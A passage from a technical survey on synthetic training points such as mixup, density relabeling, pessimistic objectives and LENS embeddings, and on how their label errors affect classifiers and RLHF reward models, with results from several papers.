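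This error is systematic because it depends on where the mixture falls. If the true value dips between two examples, every mixture near the midpoint gets a label that is too high, and drawing more mixtures doesn't average the error away. If the true value peaks between them, the labels are too low. For example, when very short and very long answers are both poor but medium ones are good, mixing a short answer with a long one gives a poor score to a point in the middle that should have a good one.

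A valley can also reverse a preference. Suppose that each of the two good answers was preferred to a rejected answer whose true score is 0.5, and that the blend of the two rejected answers also has a true score of 0.5. The mixed pair still has the label "preferred wins", but the blend of the good answers has a true score of only 0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it should win 43% of the time, compared with 62% for each original good answer.

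Whether such labels do harm depends on the head. If a developer fits a linear head by least squares to random mixtures of embeddings, the fitted weights are the same as without mixing, because mixing multiplies the covariance of the features and their covariance with the labels by the same factor. A linear head can't follow the valley anyway, but a head with a hidden layer could, and the mixed labels would push it to fill the valley in.

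Even when scores change linearly between two examples, probabilities do not. In the earlier example of a linear head with scores of 3 and −3, a mixture of three quarters and one quarter had a label of 0.75 and a predicted probability of 0.82. If those scores were correct, the label should have been 0.82. So the softened label that keeps a model from becoming overconfident can itself be wrong.

### Removing the intruding points

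Sohn and colleagues measured the harm from intrusion on 38 tabular datasets from OpenML, a public repository. Each had at least three classes and at most 20 features. They counted a mixed point as intruding if the nearest real example belonged to neither parent's class, then compared ordinary mixup with mixup that left those points out. Leaving them out raised accuracy by more than 1% on 24 datasets and changed it by at most 1% on the other 14. The comparison shows that intruding points did harm, but not whether mixup was better than training without it.

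On a constructed dataset in which each of two classes forms two circles, mixup was 34 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. On five real datasets, it lost about 8 to 12 points. Sohn and colleagues chose all six datasets to illustrate failure.

They also tested the labels that remain after the intruding points are gone. On 160 datasets with at most 20 features, they trained logistic regression with either the usual straight-line mixed labels or labels that follow an S-shaped curve between the two classes. The S-shaped labels gave higher accuracy on 87 datasets, the same on 23 and lower on 50. Even without collisions, straight-line labels are often not the best choice, but they are not reliably worse.

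### What people see in blended images

With images, the check is more direct because people can look at a blend and judge it. For *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) recruited 159 participants to judge blended CIFAR-10 images. In one experiment, 81 people viewed 2,070 blends, were told the two categories in each, and estimated the proportions.

On average, people judged even blends to be evenly split, but their answers followed an S-shaped curve, so a blend with a clear majority looked even more like the majority category than its weights implied. For some images, the judgments were much further from the weights. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one equal blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. They were less confident about even blends (0.63 on average) than about blends with 90% of the weight on one image (0.79), so the labels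 were hardest to judge where the curvature formula gives the largest errors. In a small follow-up, eight people could choose any category, and some assigned part of the probability to one that neither parent image belonged to.

Collins and colleagues then trained two kinds of image network on 7,000 ordinary images plus the 2,070 blends, changing only the labels on the blends. They tested the networks against labels many people had given to ordinary images.

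| Labels on the blends | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Random labels | 2.11 | 0.24 |
| Mixing weights, as in mixup | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| Proportions that people saw | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| Proportions that people saw, softened where they were unsure | 1.48 | 0.19 |

Labels based on the proportions people perceived worked no better than the mixing weights, although they described the images more accurately. They helped only after Collins and colleagues softened them to reflect uncertainty. Random labels made the log loss slightly worse but reduced the calibration error almost as much as the mixing weights did. A drop in calibration error is therefore poor evidence that synthetic labels are correct, since random labels can also lower a network's confidence.

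The set of 2,070 blends is small. Collins and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each pair of categories and applied the curves throughout full mixup training. The log loss was 1.16, compared with 1.15 for the usual labels, and the calibration error was 0.10 for both.

### Turning mixed text embeddings into sentences

People can't read a mixed embedding directly, but researchers can use a language model to try to turn it into text. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *inversedMixup* with sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. They trained a small adaptor to convert each embedding into an input that would make Llama-3-8B reproduce the original sentence. They then fed in mixed embeddings and read the output.

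Their examples include questions from TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by answer type. An equal mixture of "What is the Milky Way?", whose answer is a description, and "What year was Mercury discovered?", whose answer is a number, became "What is the name of this planet?", whose answer is neither. Even with 90% of the weight on one original, mixing a question about a state's motto with one about Elvis Presley's age produced a question about the motto of the US Air Force, and its type again matched neither original.

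Kong and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the labels of 100 such sentences. Bad labels were less common when one parent had most of the weight. Accuracy improved at every mixing ratio they tried when they replaced the mixed labels with a language model's labels for the decoded sentences.

However, their definition of intrusion is broader than Guo and colleagues'. It includes sentences that belong wholly to one parent's class, because the mixed label also assigns some probability to the other class. Almost any readable question has one main type, so almost any decoded sentence will conflict with a label split evenly between two classes.

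Decoding may also hide the problem it is meant to reveal, because the decoder produces a fluent sentence from any vector and can turn an off-manifold vector into ordinary text. The label then describes the sentence but may not fit the vector. Even for real embeddings, a decoded sentence was only about as similar to its original as another sentence of the same class. One could check the mixed vectors by embedding each decoded sentence again and measuring its distance from the vector it was decoded from.

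The accuracy results don't depend on the decoder. Kong and colleagues tested ordinary embedding mixup as a baseline on three text datasets. With one, five or ten labeled examples per class, it raised average accuracy in all nine comparisons, for instance from 47.7% to 51.6% on Yahoo questions with one example per class. With about 5,000 training examples, it lowered average accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but they are what one would expect if mixing reduces overfitting and also adds some wrong labels, since overfitting is the bigger problem when data are scarce.

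### Why longer training can make it worse

If the mixed labels contain errors, a network that trains long enough may start to fit them. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, without other augmentation such as cropping or flipping. With mixup, test error fell until about epoch 200 and then rose, whereas it did not rise with ordinary training. They found the same pattern with two other networks and on CIFAR-100, and error began to rise earlier when there were fewer images. Cropping and flipping delayed the rise but did not prevent it.

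Their explanation starts from the label errors. They show that mixup gives some points a wrong label unless each class's true probability changes linearly between examples. They then analyze a simpler problem, in which gradient descent fits the last layer of a network with squared loss and the earlier layers stay fixed. Along one direction in the space of weights, with $\theta^*$ the weight that the true labels would give and $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ the shift that the label errors cause, training follows

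$$\theta_t - \theta^* = (\theta_0 - \theta^*)\,e^{-\mu t} + (1 - e^{-\mu t})\,\theta_{\text{noise}}$$

where $t$ is training time and $\mu$ the speed of learning. If the weight starts at 0, $\theta^*$ is 1 and $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.5, the weight heads for 1.5. It passes the correct value on the way, so the error falls to zero and then grows again. If $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ is −0.5 instead, the weight rises to 0.5 and stops there, and the error never turns upward. The formula thus allows a U-shaped error curve without guaranteeing one. The general theorem has the same limitation, because it gives only an upper bound on the test error.

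The earlier layers are fixed in this analysis, as in a frozen backbone, but the inputs are mixed before they reach those layers. If a developer instead mixes the embeddings and fits a linear head by least squares, the label errors don't change the final weights, as shown above. The analysis therefore applies more directly to heads with a hidden layer.

Several experiments support the explanation. In a regression task where a second network supplied the true values, the error began rising sooner when the mixing weight was fixed at one half, which maximizes $w(1-w)$, than when the weights were random. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, switching from mixup to ordinary training partway through prevented the decline, if the switch came neither too early nor too late.

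Another possible cause of the rising test error is that a network trained with mixup rarely sees an unmixed image. Liu and colleagues tested a variant called RegMixup, which adds the mixed loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it. With a weight of 2 on the mixed loss, test error rose almost exactly as in standard mixup. With a weight of 0.1, it still rose, but later. A lack of unmixed images therefore can't be the whole cause. This weight corresponds to $\gamma$, the weight on synthetic vectors in a reward head's training objective, so a small $\gamma$ may delay the problem without removing it.

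On CIFAR-10 images with heavy added noise, however, accuracy kept improving throughout mixup training. The labels that hurt accuracy on ordinary images apparently did not hurt it there.

### Evidence that intrusion is rare or does little harm

Collisions should be rarer in embeddings than in small tables. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues, 2023) measures intrusion distance, the squared distance from a mixed embedding to the nearest real one from a class that isn't part of the mixture. For five mixing methods, each with a ResNet-18, the average over the CIFAR-100 training set was between 0.45 and 0.47.

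The methods differed more in accuracy than in intrusion distance. Manifold Mixup reached 80.0%, while the best of the five reached 81.9%, so differences in intrusion distance are unlikely to explain which method works best. Venkataramanan and colleagues suggest that real data occupy so little of the embedding space that mixed points nearly always fall in empty regions between classes.

A calculation supports this. With thousands of independent features and classes that are not far apart, the squared distance from a midpoint is about half the total variance to either parent and about 1.5 times the total variance to an unrelated real example. The nearest real example is almost always a parent, so the test that Sohn and colleagues used would find hardly any intrusion. Their results come from datasets with at most 20 features and may be weak evidence about embeddings with 4,096.

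The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Venkataramanan and colleagues give no comparable figure for real examples, so it is unclear whether 0.46 is large. An average can also hide a few close collisions. The methods spread their embeddings differently, so the same distance can mean different things in a tight cluster and a loose one.

If distant pairs cause most of the label error, giving them less weight should help. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022) tested this in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*. Their method, Local Mixup, reduces a mixed example's weight in the loss as the distance between the two examples it combines grows. On two intertwined spirals, where a line between distant points of one class often crosses the other class, the best setting discarded most pairs. It clearly beat ordinary mixup there, but the gains on images were small.

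| Dataset | Error without mixing | Error with mixup | Error with Local Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98% | 4.13% | 4.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.20% | 6.36% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | 10.01% | 8.31% | 8.20% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, most of the improvement came from mixing itself. Baena and colleagues also chose the strength of the weighting by its test error, which favors their method. When they discarded distant pairs entirely on the image datasets, the error was no lower than with mixup or with no mixing. They suggest that some distant mixtures act as useful regularizers even if others collide with real examples.

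Abhishek and colleagues' method, which keeps each mixture close to one real example, brought gains of similar size. With one fixed setting, its error was 0 to 1.2 percentage points lower than mixup's on six image datasets.

### Wrong or merely untestable?

The studies above disagree about whether a point off the manifold has a true label. Guo and colleagues treat the labeling function as undefined there, so a label given to such a point can't be false. They count any function that labels every real example correctly as a perfect classifier, whatever it does elsewhere. Liu and colleagues assume that every point has a true label, even a blend that no camera could produce, and they count a mixed label as noise wherever it differs from the true one. The curvature formula depends on the same assumption, since it uses the true value at the midpoint.

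Neither position is quite enough for embeddings, because synthetic vectors almost never match real responses exactly, but some may still lie close to them. A practical definition would call a synthetic label wrong to the extent that nearby real responses deserve a different one, and untestable if there are none nearby. A developer could estimate the extent of both problems by adapting the hidden-data test that Hassanat and colleagues used for SMOTE, comparing each synthetic label with the labels of the closest hidden examples and counting the synthetic points that have no real neighbor.

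An untestable label can still affect the scores of real responses. In the valley example, suppose no training response lies near the midpoint. A label of 1 there doesn't contradict any training data, and a flexible head learns a flat score between the two good answers. If a language model later writes a response near the midpoint, a judge who read it would rate it 0.2, but the reward model would score it close to 1. Relabeling the midpoint before training would require estimating that 0.2 from something other than the two parents.

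## What label should a synthetic point away from the data receive?

A developer can copy the label of one parent example, average the labels of both parents, ask a second model, mark the point as uncertain, or lower its score. Each choice is a guess about responses that nobody has judged, and each is badly wrong in some cases. If the developer will later search for high-scoring responses, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because the search selects overrated responses. Lowering scores protects best against overestimates, but it can also make the search miss good responses.

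### One point under five rules

Suppose a single number describes each response. Acceptable responses cluster around 1 and unacceptable ones around 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer mixes a typical response from each cluster, giving the acceptable one 60% of the weight. The mixture lands at 0.6, which is four standard deviations from the acceptable cluster and six from the unacceptable one, and there are no training examples there. Its correct label is the share of judges who would accept a real response at that position, which could be 0.9 or 0.2.

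| Rule | Formula | Label at 0.6 | Hidden assumption | Error if 0.9 is correct | Error if 0.2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | label of the nearer parent | 1 | quality stays the same between parent and point | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Average | $\lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2$ | 0.6 | quality changes evenly between the parents | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Relabel by class density | $p_1(z)/(p_0(z)+p_1(z))$ | 0.99995 | the second model is right where it has no data | +0.1 | +0.8 |
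| Declare uncertain | $1/K$ for $K$ outcomes | 0.5 | the parents say nothing about the point | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Push down | add $\alpha f(z)$ to the loss | none | a high score here is probably a mistake | down to −0.9 | down to −0.2 |

SMOTE and LENS, the method for training reward models on synthetic embeddings, both copy labels from real examples to synthetic ones. Mixup averages the labels instead, which often gives wrong labels for tabular and image data. If judges would accept only 20% of responses at the synthetic point's position, the first four rules all give it too high a label.

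### Asking a second model

GenLabel, the method that Sohn and colleagues propose, estimates how densely each class fills the space around a mixed point. It fits a density $p_c$ to each class, either a normal distribution or a sum of small normal bumps centered on the training examples. The new label gives class $c$ the probability

$$y_c = \frac{p_c(z)}{\sum_{c'} p_{c'}(z)}$$

By Bayes' rule, this is correct if the classes are equally common and the densities are accurate. In the example, both densities are close to zero at 0.6, but one is about 22,000 times the other, so the label is almost certain. The formula uses only the ratio, so it can't indicate that a point belongs to neither class. The near-certainty comes entirely from the assumed shape of the tails, where there are no examples to check it.

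Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect density model will mislabel some points, so they blend the new label with mixup's average and choose the proportions by cross-validation. They tested the method with logistic regression on 109 small tabular datasets, chosen from 160 because the density model classified more than 95% of their training examples correctly.

| GenLabel compared with | Better by over 0.5 points | Within 0.5 points | Worse by over 0.5 points |
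|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 59.6% of datasets | 17.4% | 23.0% |
| Mixup without intruding points | 56.9% | 16.5% | 26.6% |
| The density model alone, as a classifier | 44.0% | 23.9% | 32.1% |
| Training without mixing | 37.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

Relabeling usually improved mixup, but even on datasets that suited the method, relabeled mixup beat ordinary training only slightly more often than it lost. The method would probably work less well on embeddings, because a normal distribution over 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate for each class.

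*inversedMixup* turns mixed embeddings into sentences, replacing the point as well as its label. Kong and colleagues ask Llama-3-8B to pick one class for each sentence from a list, then train the classifier on the sentence. The classifier computes a new embedding from the sentence, so it never trains on the off-manifold vector.

With one labeled example per class, inversedMixup reached 54.9% accuracy on Yahoo questions, compared with 51.6% for ordinary mixup. With 5,000 training examples, ordinary mixup lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 67.9%, while inversedMixup raised it to 70.3%. With the full AG News training data, inversedMixup recovered most of the accuracy that mixup lost but was still slightly less accurate than no augmentation (89.7% against 90.0%). Llama writes the sentences, so its general knowledge of language may account for part of the improvement.

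If label errors limit the method, a better labeler should help. Kong and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-4o as the labeler and repeated all twelve combinations of dataset and sample size. Average accuracy rose in three combinations, by at most 0.2 points, stayed the same in four and fell in five. The largest fall was from 77.7% to 69.4%, on AG News with one example per class. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of this may be chance, but the results show no sign that GPT-4o's labels were more useful.

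Neither study tested a relabeler that shares the mistakes of the model in training, but the effect can be worked out for the extreme case, where a model labels its own synthetic points. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, so a label equal to the prediction gives a gradient of zero and the model learns nothing from the point. Rounding the prediction to a hard label is worse. If the model predicts 0.8 for a point that should be labeled 0.2, the label becomes 1 and training makes the model more confident in its mistake.

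Relabeling with a separate model doesn't solve the problem if that model learned from the same judges. In the earlier example, the judges' bias toward long answers turned a true score difference of 0.8 into −0.2. A model trained on their verdicts would give the better answer a 45% chance of winning instead of 69%, and would repeat this error on every similar synthetic pair.

Agreement between two models can also be misleading. Suppose each mislabels 20% of points in a two-class task, and a developer keeps only the points on which they agree. If their mistakes are independent, about 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every point, and 20% of the labels are wrong. A relabeler therefore needs information that the reward model lacks, such as verdicts from different judges.

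### Declaring the point uncertain

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat points on and off the manifold differently. (The first author is not the Kong of *inversedMixup*.) They fine-tuned BERT to classify text by minimizing

$$L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_{\text{on}} R_{\text{on}} + \lambda_{\text{off}} R_{\text{off}}$$

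with both weights set to 1. For $R_{\text{on}}$, they shift a text's input embeddings slightly, in the direction that makes its final features more like those of another training example. The label is 90% the text's own class and 10% the other's. For $R_{\text{off}}$, they shift the input in the direction that most increases the loss, and they penalize the model unless it spreads its probability evenly over all the classes.

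"On" and "off" describe the direction of the shift more than its size. The default off-manifold shift is 0.001 per coordinate, ten times the default on-manifold shift. Yet with $R_{\text{on}}$ alone, a shift of up to 0.01 gave the best calibration on one dataset. The researchers rely on earlier work for the claim that directions that increase the loss lead off the manifold.

The table shows expected calibration error in percent on newsgroup posts, scientific articles and Yahoo questions.

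| Training | 20 Newsgroups | Web of Science | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.61 | 6.74 | 10.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.17 | 4.43 | 4.24 |
| Mixup of input embeddings | 9.02 | 4.21 | 5.18 |
| Mixup of last-layer features | 7.78 | 6.68 | 6.07 |
| Penalty on confidence, real examples only | 6.10 | 3.35 | 2.96 |
| Both regularizers | 4.43 | 3.04 | 3.42 |

The method also had the lowest error on versions of all three datasets with some classes held out, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning. A confidence penalty that uses no synthetic points came close to the method on two of the three datasets and beat it on Yahoo. Mixing last-layer features, a form of Manifold Mixup, reduced the error on all three datasets, but by less than temperature scaling on two of them.

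Kong and colleagues then removed each regularizer in turn. On 20 Newsgroups, they also measured how well low confidence identified movie reviews, which belong to none of the classes. The detection score averages F1 over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Regularizers | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection of movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.55% | 11.61% | 21.65 |
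| Off-manifold only | 83.90% | 7.98% | 55.40 |
| On-manifold only, best-calibrated setting | 85.69% | 4.43% | 38.00 |
| Both | 84.53% | 4.43% | 63.92 |

With a well-chosen shift, the on-manifold regularizer alone calibrated the model on familiar text as well as both regularizers together did. Adding the uncertain points helped with unfamiliar text but lowered accuracy by about one point.

The distance of the off-manifold points from the data also mattered. Points too close to real text made the model underconfident on real text as well, which sharply raised calibration error. Points too far away made the model worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

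In a preference model, unlike in a classifier, labeling a pair 0.5 to express uncertainty also trains the model to give the two responses equal scores. If a developer pairs a synthetic vector with an excellent real response and labels the pair 0.5, training pulls the synthetic vector's score up toward that of the real response. Expressing uncertainty about a point therefore does not give it a low score, and only a low score discourages a policy from moving there.

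### Ties between real videos

Equal scores can be useful when two examples are about equally good. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models for generated videos partly on ties. Both videos in each tie were real data points that annotators had watched but not compared with each other. The annotators gave each video a pass or a fail on criteria such as physical plausibility, and the researchers treated any two passing videos as tied, even if they came from different prompts.

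For a tie with score difference $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss on a pair labeled as a tie is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Labeling two passing videos as a tie therefore penalizes a difference between their scores. Pairs of a passing and a failing video don't restrict such differences, so a reward model trained only on those pairs may give some passing videos very high scores because of an irrelevant feature, which a video generator can then learn to produce.

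Lian and colleagues trained one reward model on pass-fail pairs only and another on 350,000 pass-fail pairs and 150,000 ties between passing videos. For a third, they added 150,000 ties between failing videos. They then used each reward model to train HunyuanVideo, an openly released video generator, and scored its output with two other automatic measures.

| Reward model's training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity of videos | Motion quality of videos |
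|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | n/a | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass-fail | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass-fail and pass-pass ties | 78.27% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Pass-fail, pass-pass and fail-fail ties | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

The reward models differ by less than one point in accuracy, but the generators trained on them differ much more. Ties between passing videos also raised human fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886 with a second reward model architecture.

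Lian and colleagues attribute the poor result with failing videos to false ties, since one video may fail narrowly and another completely. That is plausible, but the third model also used a different loss function, so the extra ties may not be the only cause. They advise using ties only for criteria on which a shared pass means equal quality, which may be true of having the right number of limbs but not of beauty. Nobody has given a synthetic vector a pass, so treating two of them as tied would depend on the same assumption as copying labels.

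### Pushing the score down

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) addresses design problems in which an engineer has a fixed table of designs and their measured performance, such as superconducting materials and their critical temperatures. The engineer trains a network to predict performance, then searches for the design with the highest prediction. Developers who train a reward model on a fixed set of judgments and then optimize a policy against it are in much the same position. In both cases, the search favors inputs that the model scores too highly, and no new measurements correct the model.

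Conservative Objective Models (COMs) run this search during training and lower the scores of what it finds.

1. Start from a real design $x_0$ with measured performance $y$, and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model $f$. This gives a new design $x_T$ with a higher prediction.
2. Update the model to reduce the loss below.
3. Repeat with the updated model, so that the search keeps finding whatever the model overrates now.
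4. After training, start from the best real design and take 50 steps of gradient ascent to get the final answer.

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_0)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_0)\big]\Big)$$

The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers predictions for the designs that the search found and raises them for real designs, so that predictions don't become too low everywhere. The final search is the same length as the searches in training, so it should stay in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

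The formula also shows why too much pessimism is a risk. If the network could set every prediction separately, the loss would be lowest at

$$f(x) = y(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)} - 1\right)$$

where $D(x)$ is how common a design is in the data and $\mu(x)$ is how often the search ends there. A design that is twice as common among the search results as in the data loses $\alpha$. If the design isn't in the data at all, $D(x)$ is zero and its prediction has no lower limit, however good the design is. With a large $\alpha$, the final search can't leave the data.

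A real network is smooth, so it can't lower its prediction at one point indefinitely without affecting predictions at neighboring points. Trabucco and colleagues also adjust $\alpha$ automatically. On tasks with continuous designs, they allow the average prediction for search results to exceed the average for real designs by half a standard deviation of the measurements.

They describe the trained model as a lower bound on true performance near the data, but their theorem bounds only the average prediction over the search results. That average is no higher than the average true value if $\alpha$ is large enough and certain assumptions about smoothness and how the network trains hold. The model can still overrate individual designs. If two designs both have a true value of 1 and the model predicts 3 and −2, the average prediction of 0.5 satisfies the bound, but anyone choosing by score would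 take the design predicted at 3.

Each method proposed 128 designs for each of seven benchmark tasks. COMs' best designs had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method, gradient ascent on the mean of several models. The median design shows the benefits and drawbacks of pessimism more clearly. These are the results for six of the tasks.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent, median | COMs, median |
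|---|---|---|---|
| Robot controller (5,126 network weights) | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| DNA sequence for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| DNA sequence for protein binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

COMs did far better on the three robot tasks, where plain ascent produced mostly bad designs. On the protein-binding and superconductor tasks, plain ascent found designs better than any in the data, and the pessimism in COMs removed part or all of that improvement. Plain ascent could also find good designs if stopped after a well-chosen number of steps, but its designs got worse if it continued, while those from COMs stayed good.

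An engineer can simulate a robot with any dimensions, but in reward modeling, gradient ascent on an embedding can end at a vector that no text produces. Lowering that vector's score changes the scores of real responses only through shared weights, and it may lower the scores of good responses along with bad ones.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid this problem by searching through real text. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. It uses best-of-$n$ selection to find a high-scoring response, then lowers that response's score relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses. The full objective is

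$$\min_r \;\big[V_r(\text{best-of-}n) - V_r(\text{reference})\big] + \beta\, L_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

where $V_r$ is the average score and $L_{\text{pref}}$ the usual loss on human preferences. The two averages cover the same prompts, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels. A selected response can keep a high score only if lowering it would make the model fit the preferences worse. A larger $\beta$ gives the preferences more weight and so limits the pessimism.

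On a standard dataset of Reddit post summaries, Xu and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ selections with human-written summaries. Summaries selected by the ordinary reward model won 32.0% of the time, and those selected by the pessimistic one won 39.2%. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning without a Kullback-Leibler penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point but still generally matched or beat leading methods that keep such a penalty, so the pessimistic scores seem to have largely substituted for it.

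Under standard assumptions, best-of-$n$ selection with PET is guaranteed in theory to do about as well as with any other reward model, provided the preference data cover the responses that the other model would select. The guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of response that people would like better than anything in the data. PET may give that response a low score, and the policy would then get little reward for producing it.

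## What happens when reward models are trained on synthetic embeddings?

Synthetic embeddings can make a reward model better or worse at choosing responses, depending on how the developer generates them. In LENS, the main experiment so far, embeddings from a small generative network improved selection, while cruder random methods had little effect or did harm. But the researchers measured that improvement mostly with another reward model, and they did not run reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model. In reinforcement learning experiments with simulated robots, synthetic points helped when they stayed close to real data.

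### How LENS makes a synthetic pair

Tao and colleagues presented LENS at NeurIPS 2025. A frozen language model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first turns each prompt and response into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A variational autoencoder then learns to compress these vectors. Like DeepSMOTE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder maps each vector to a normal distribution over short codes instead of a single code. Nearby codes should therefore decode to similar vectors.

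1. Train the autoencoder on the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, with codes of 16 numbers.
2. Add normally distributed noise to the code of each real embedding, several times over.
3. Keep the noisy codes with the highest likelihood under the learned distribution, which are those closest to its mean.
4. Decode them into synthetic embeddings.
5. Pair preferred embeddings with rejected ones, real or synthetic, and label the preferred one as the winner.
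6. Train a reward head with one hidden layer on all the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

For a preferred response with code distribution $q^+$ and a rejected one with $q^-$, the autoencoder minimizes

$$L_{\text{recon}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \gamma\, W_2(q^+, q^-)$$

For both responses, the first two terms penalize poor reconstruction and codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The third pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses apart, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The encoder has separate output layers for the two kinds of response, so each example is generated with a known label.

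The noise is small. With a variance of 0.01 per coordinate, it moves a code by about 0.4, while a typical code drawn from a standard normal distribution in 16 dimensions is about 4 from the center.

### Better selection from one generator, worse from another

Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF (human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (comparisons of Reddit summaries). Each trained reward model chose the best of 16 responses to every test prompt. A reward model from the Skywork family then scored the chosen responses, and these gold scores served as the measure of true quality. The table gives the average gold score as the training set grows to two, four and eight times its original size.

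| Method | HH-RLHF: real pairs only | 2× | 4× | 8× | TL;DR: real pairs only | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sampling from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Synthetic text, embedding head | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
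| Synthetic text, full fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |

For example, one TL;DR post was by a student too nervous to invite a classmate to a movie. The head trained with LENS chose a summary with a gold score of 3.4, while the head trained only on real pairs chose one with a score of −0.3.

The first three methods use the same real pairs and the same kind of head, so the differences in their results come from the synthetic vectors. On both datasets, results got worse each time more vectors were sampled from a normal distribution. A systematic error would produce this pattern, although the share of real pairs in the data also shrank. Vectors sampled this way probably don't correspond to any particular prompt or response. If so, a pair of them can teach the reward model only how preferred and rejected responses differ on average.

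LENS also beat synthetic text baselines, in which Llama wrote new responses to the training prompts. It did so even though the reward model that ranked those responses had been trained on more than 100,000 pairs from the same dataset. LENS was also much faster, taking 0.4 hours in total on one GPU, compared with 5.2 hours for text.

If the autoencoder was trained only on the 1,000 seed pairs, its synthetic vectors are a function of those pairs and random noise, so they contain no new information about what people prefer. Any gain over training on the real pairs alone must come from making better use of them, as a regularizer does. The head has about a million weights, which left plenty of room for regularization to help. Early stopping was already used, but the comparison doesn't include other simple remedies, such as a linear head, a penalty on large weights, or compressing the embeddings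 before training. One of these might have achieved much of the same gain.

Fourfold augmentation raised the score with all six language models tested, by between 0.31 (Llama-3.2-3B) and 0.78 (Qwen-2.5-14B). With 100 real pairs, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, and LENS still had an advantage with 50,000 pairs.

### Which parts of the generator matter

Further experiments on HH-RLHF used fourfold augmentation and changed one setting at a time. The standard version scored 1.96, though the main results list 1.94 for the same setup. The head trained without synthetic data scored 1.43.

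| Change to LENS | Gold score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.96 |
| Noise variance of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Noise variance of 1 | 1.51 |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 instead of 1 | 1.48 |
| $\beta$ = 5 | 1.23 |
| Same output layers for preferred and rejected responses | 1.47 |
| Entirely separate networks for preferred and rejected responses | 1.35 |

Nearly all the gain disappears when the encoder treats preferred and rejected responses alike. So the generator has to process the two labels differently, not just add noise in a compressed space. This could help by replacing the quirks of each response with features typical of its label, but it could also create a difference between the two groups that real responses lack. In a related result, Tao and colleagues found that raising the separation term's $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 helped, but 0.5 or 1 made the results worse, which they attribute to synthetic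 pairs that were too easy to tell apart.

The noise results are harder to interpret. The score stayed slightly above the baseline even with a noise variance of 1, which equals the variance of the standard normal distribution. One would expect noise that large to destroy most of the information a code contains about its response. The likelihood filter may have removed the worst codes, or the real pairs may have kept the head accurate.

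The gain may also come from compression. The decoder's last hidden layer has 64 units, so every synthetic embedding lies in a flat slice of at most 64 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional space. Training on such vectors emphasizes a few broad patterns shared by many responses. One could test this explanation by decoding the real codes without noise and training on the resulting embeddings.

### What the theorems guarantee

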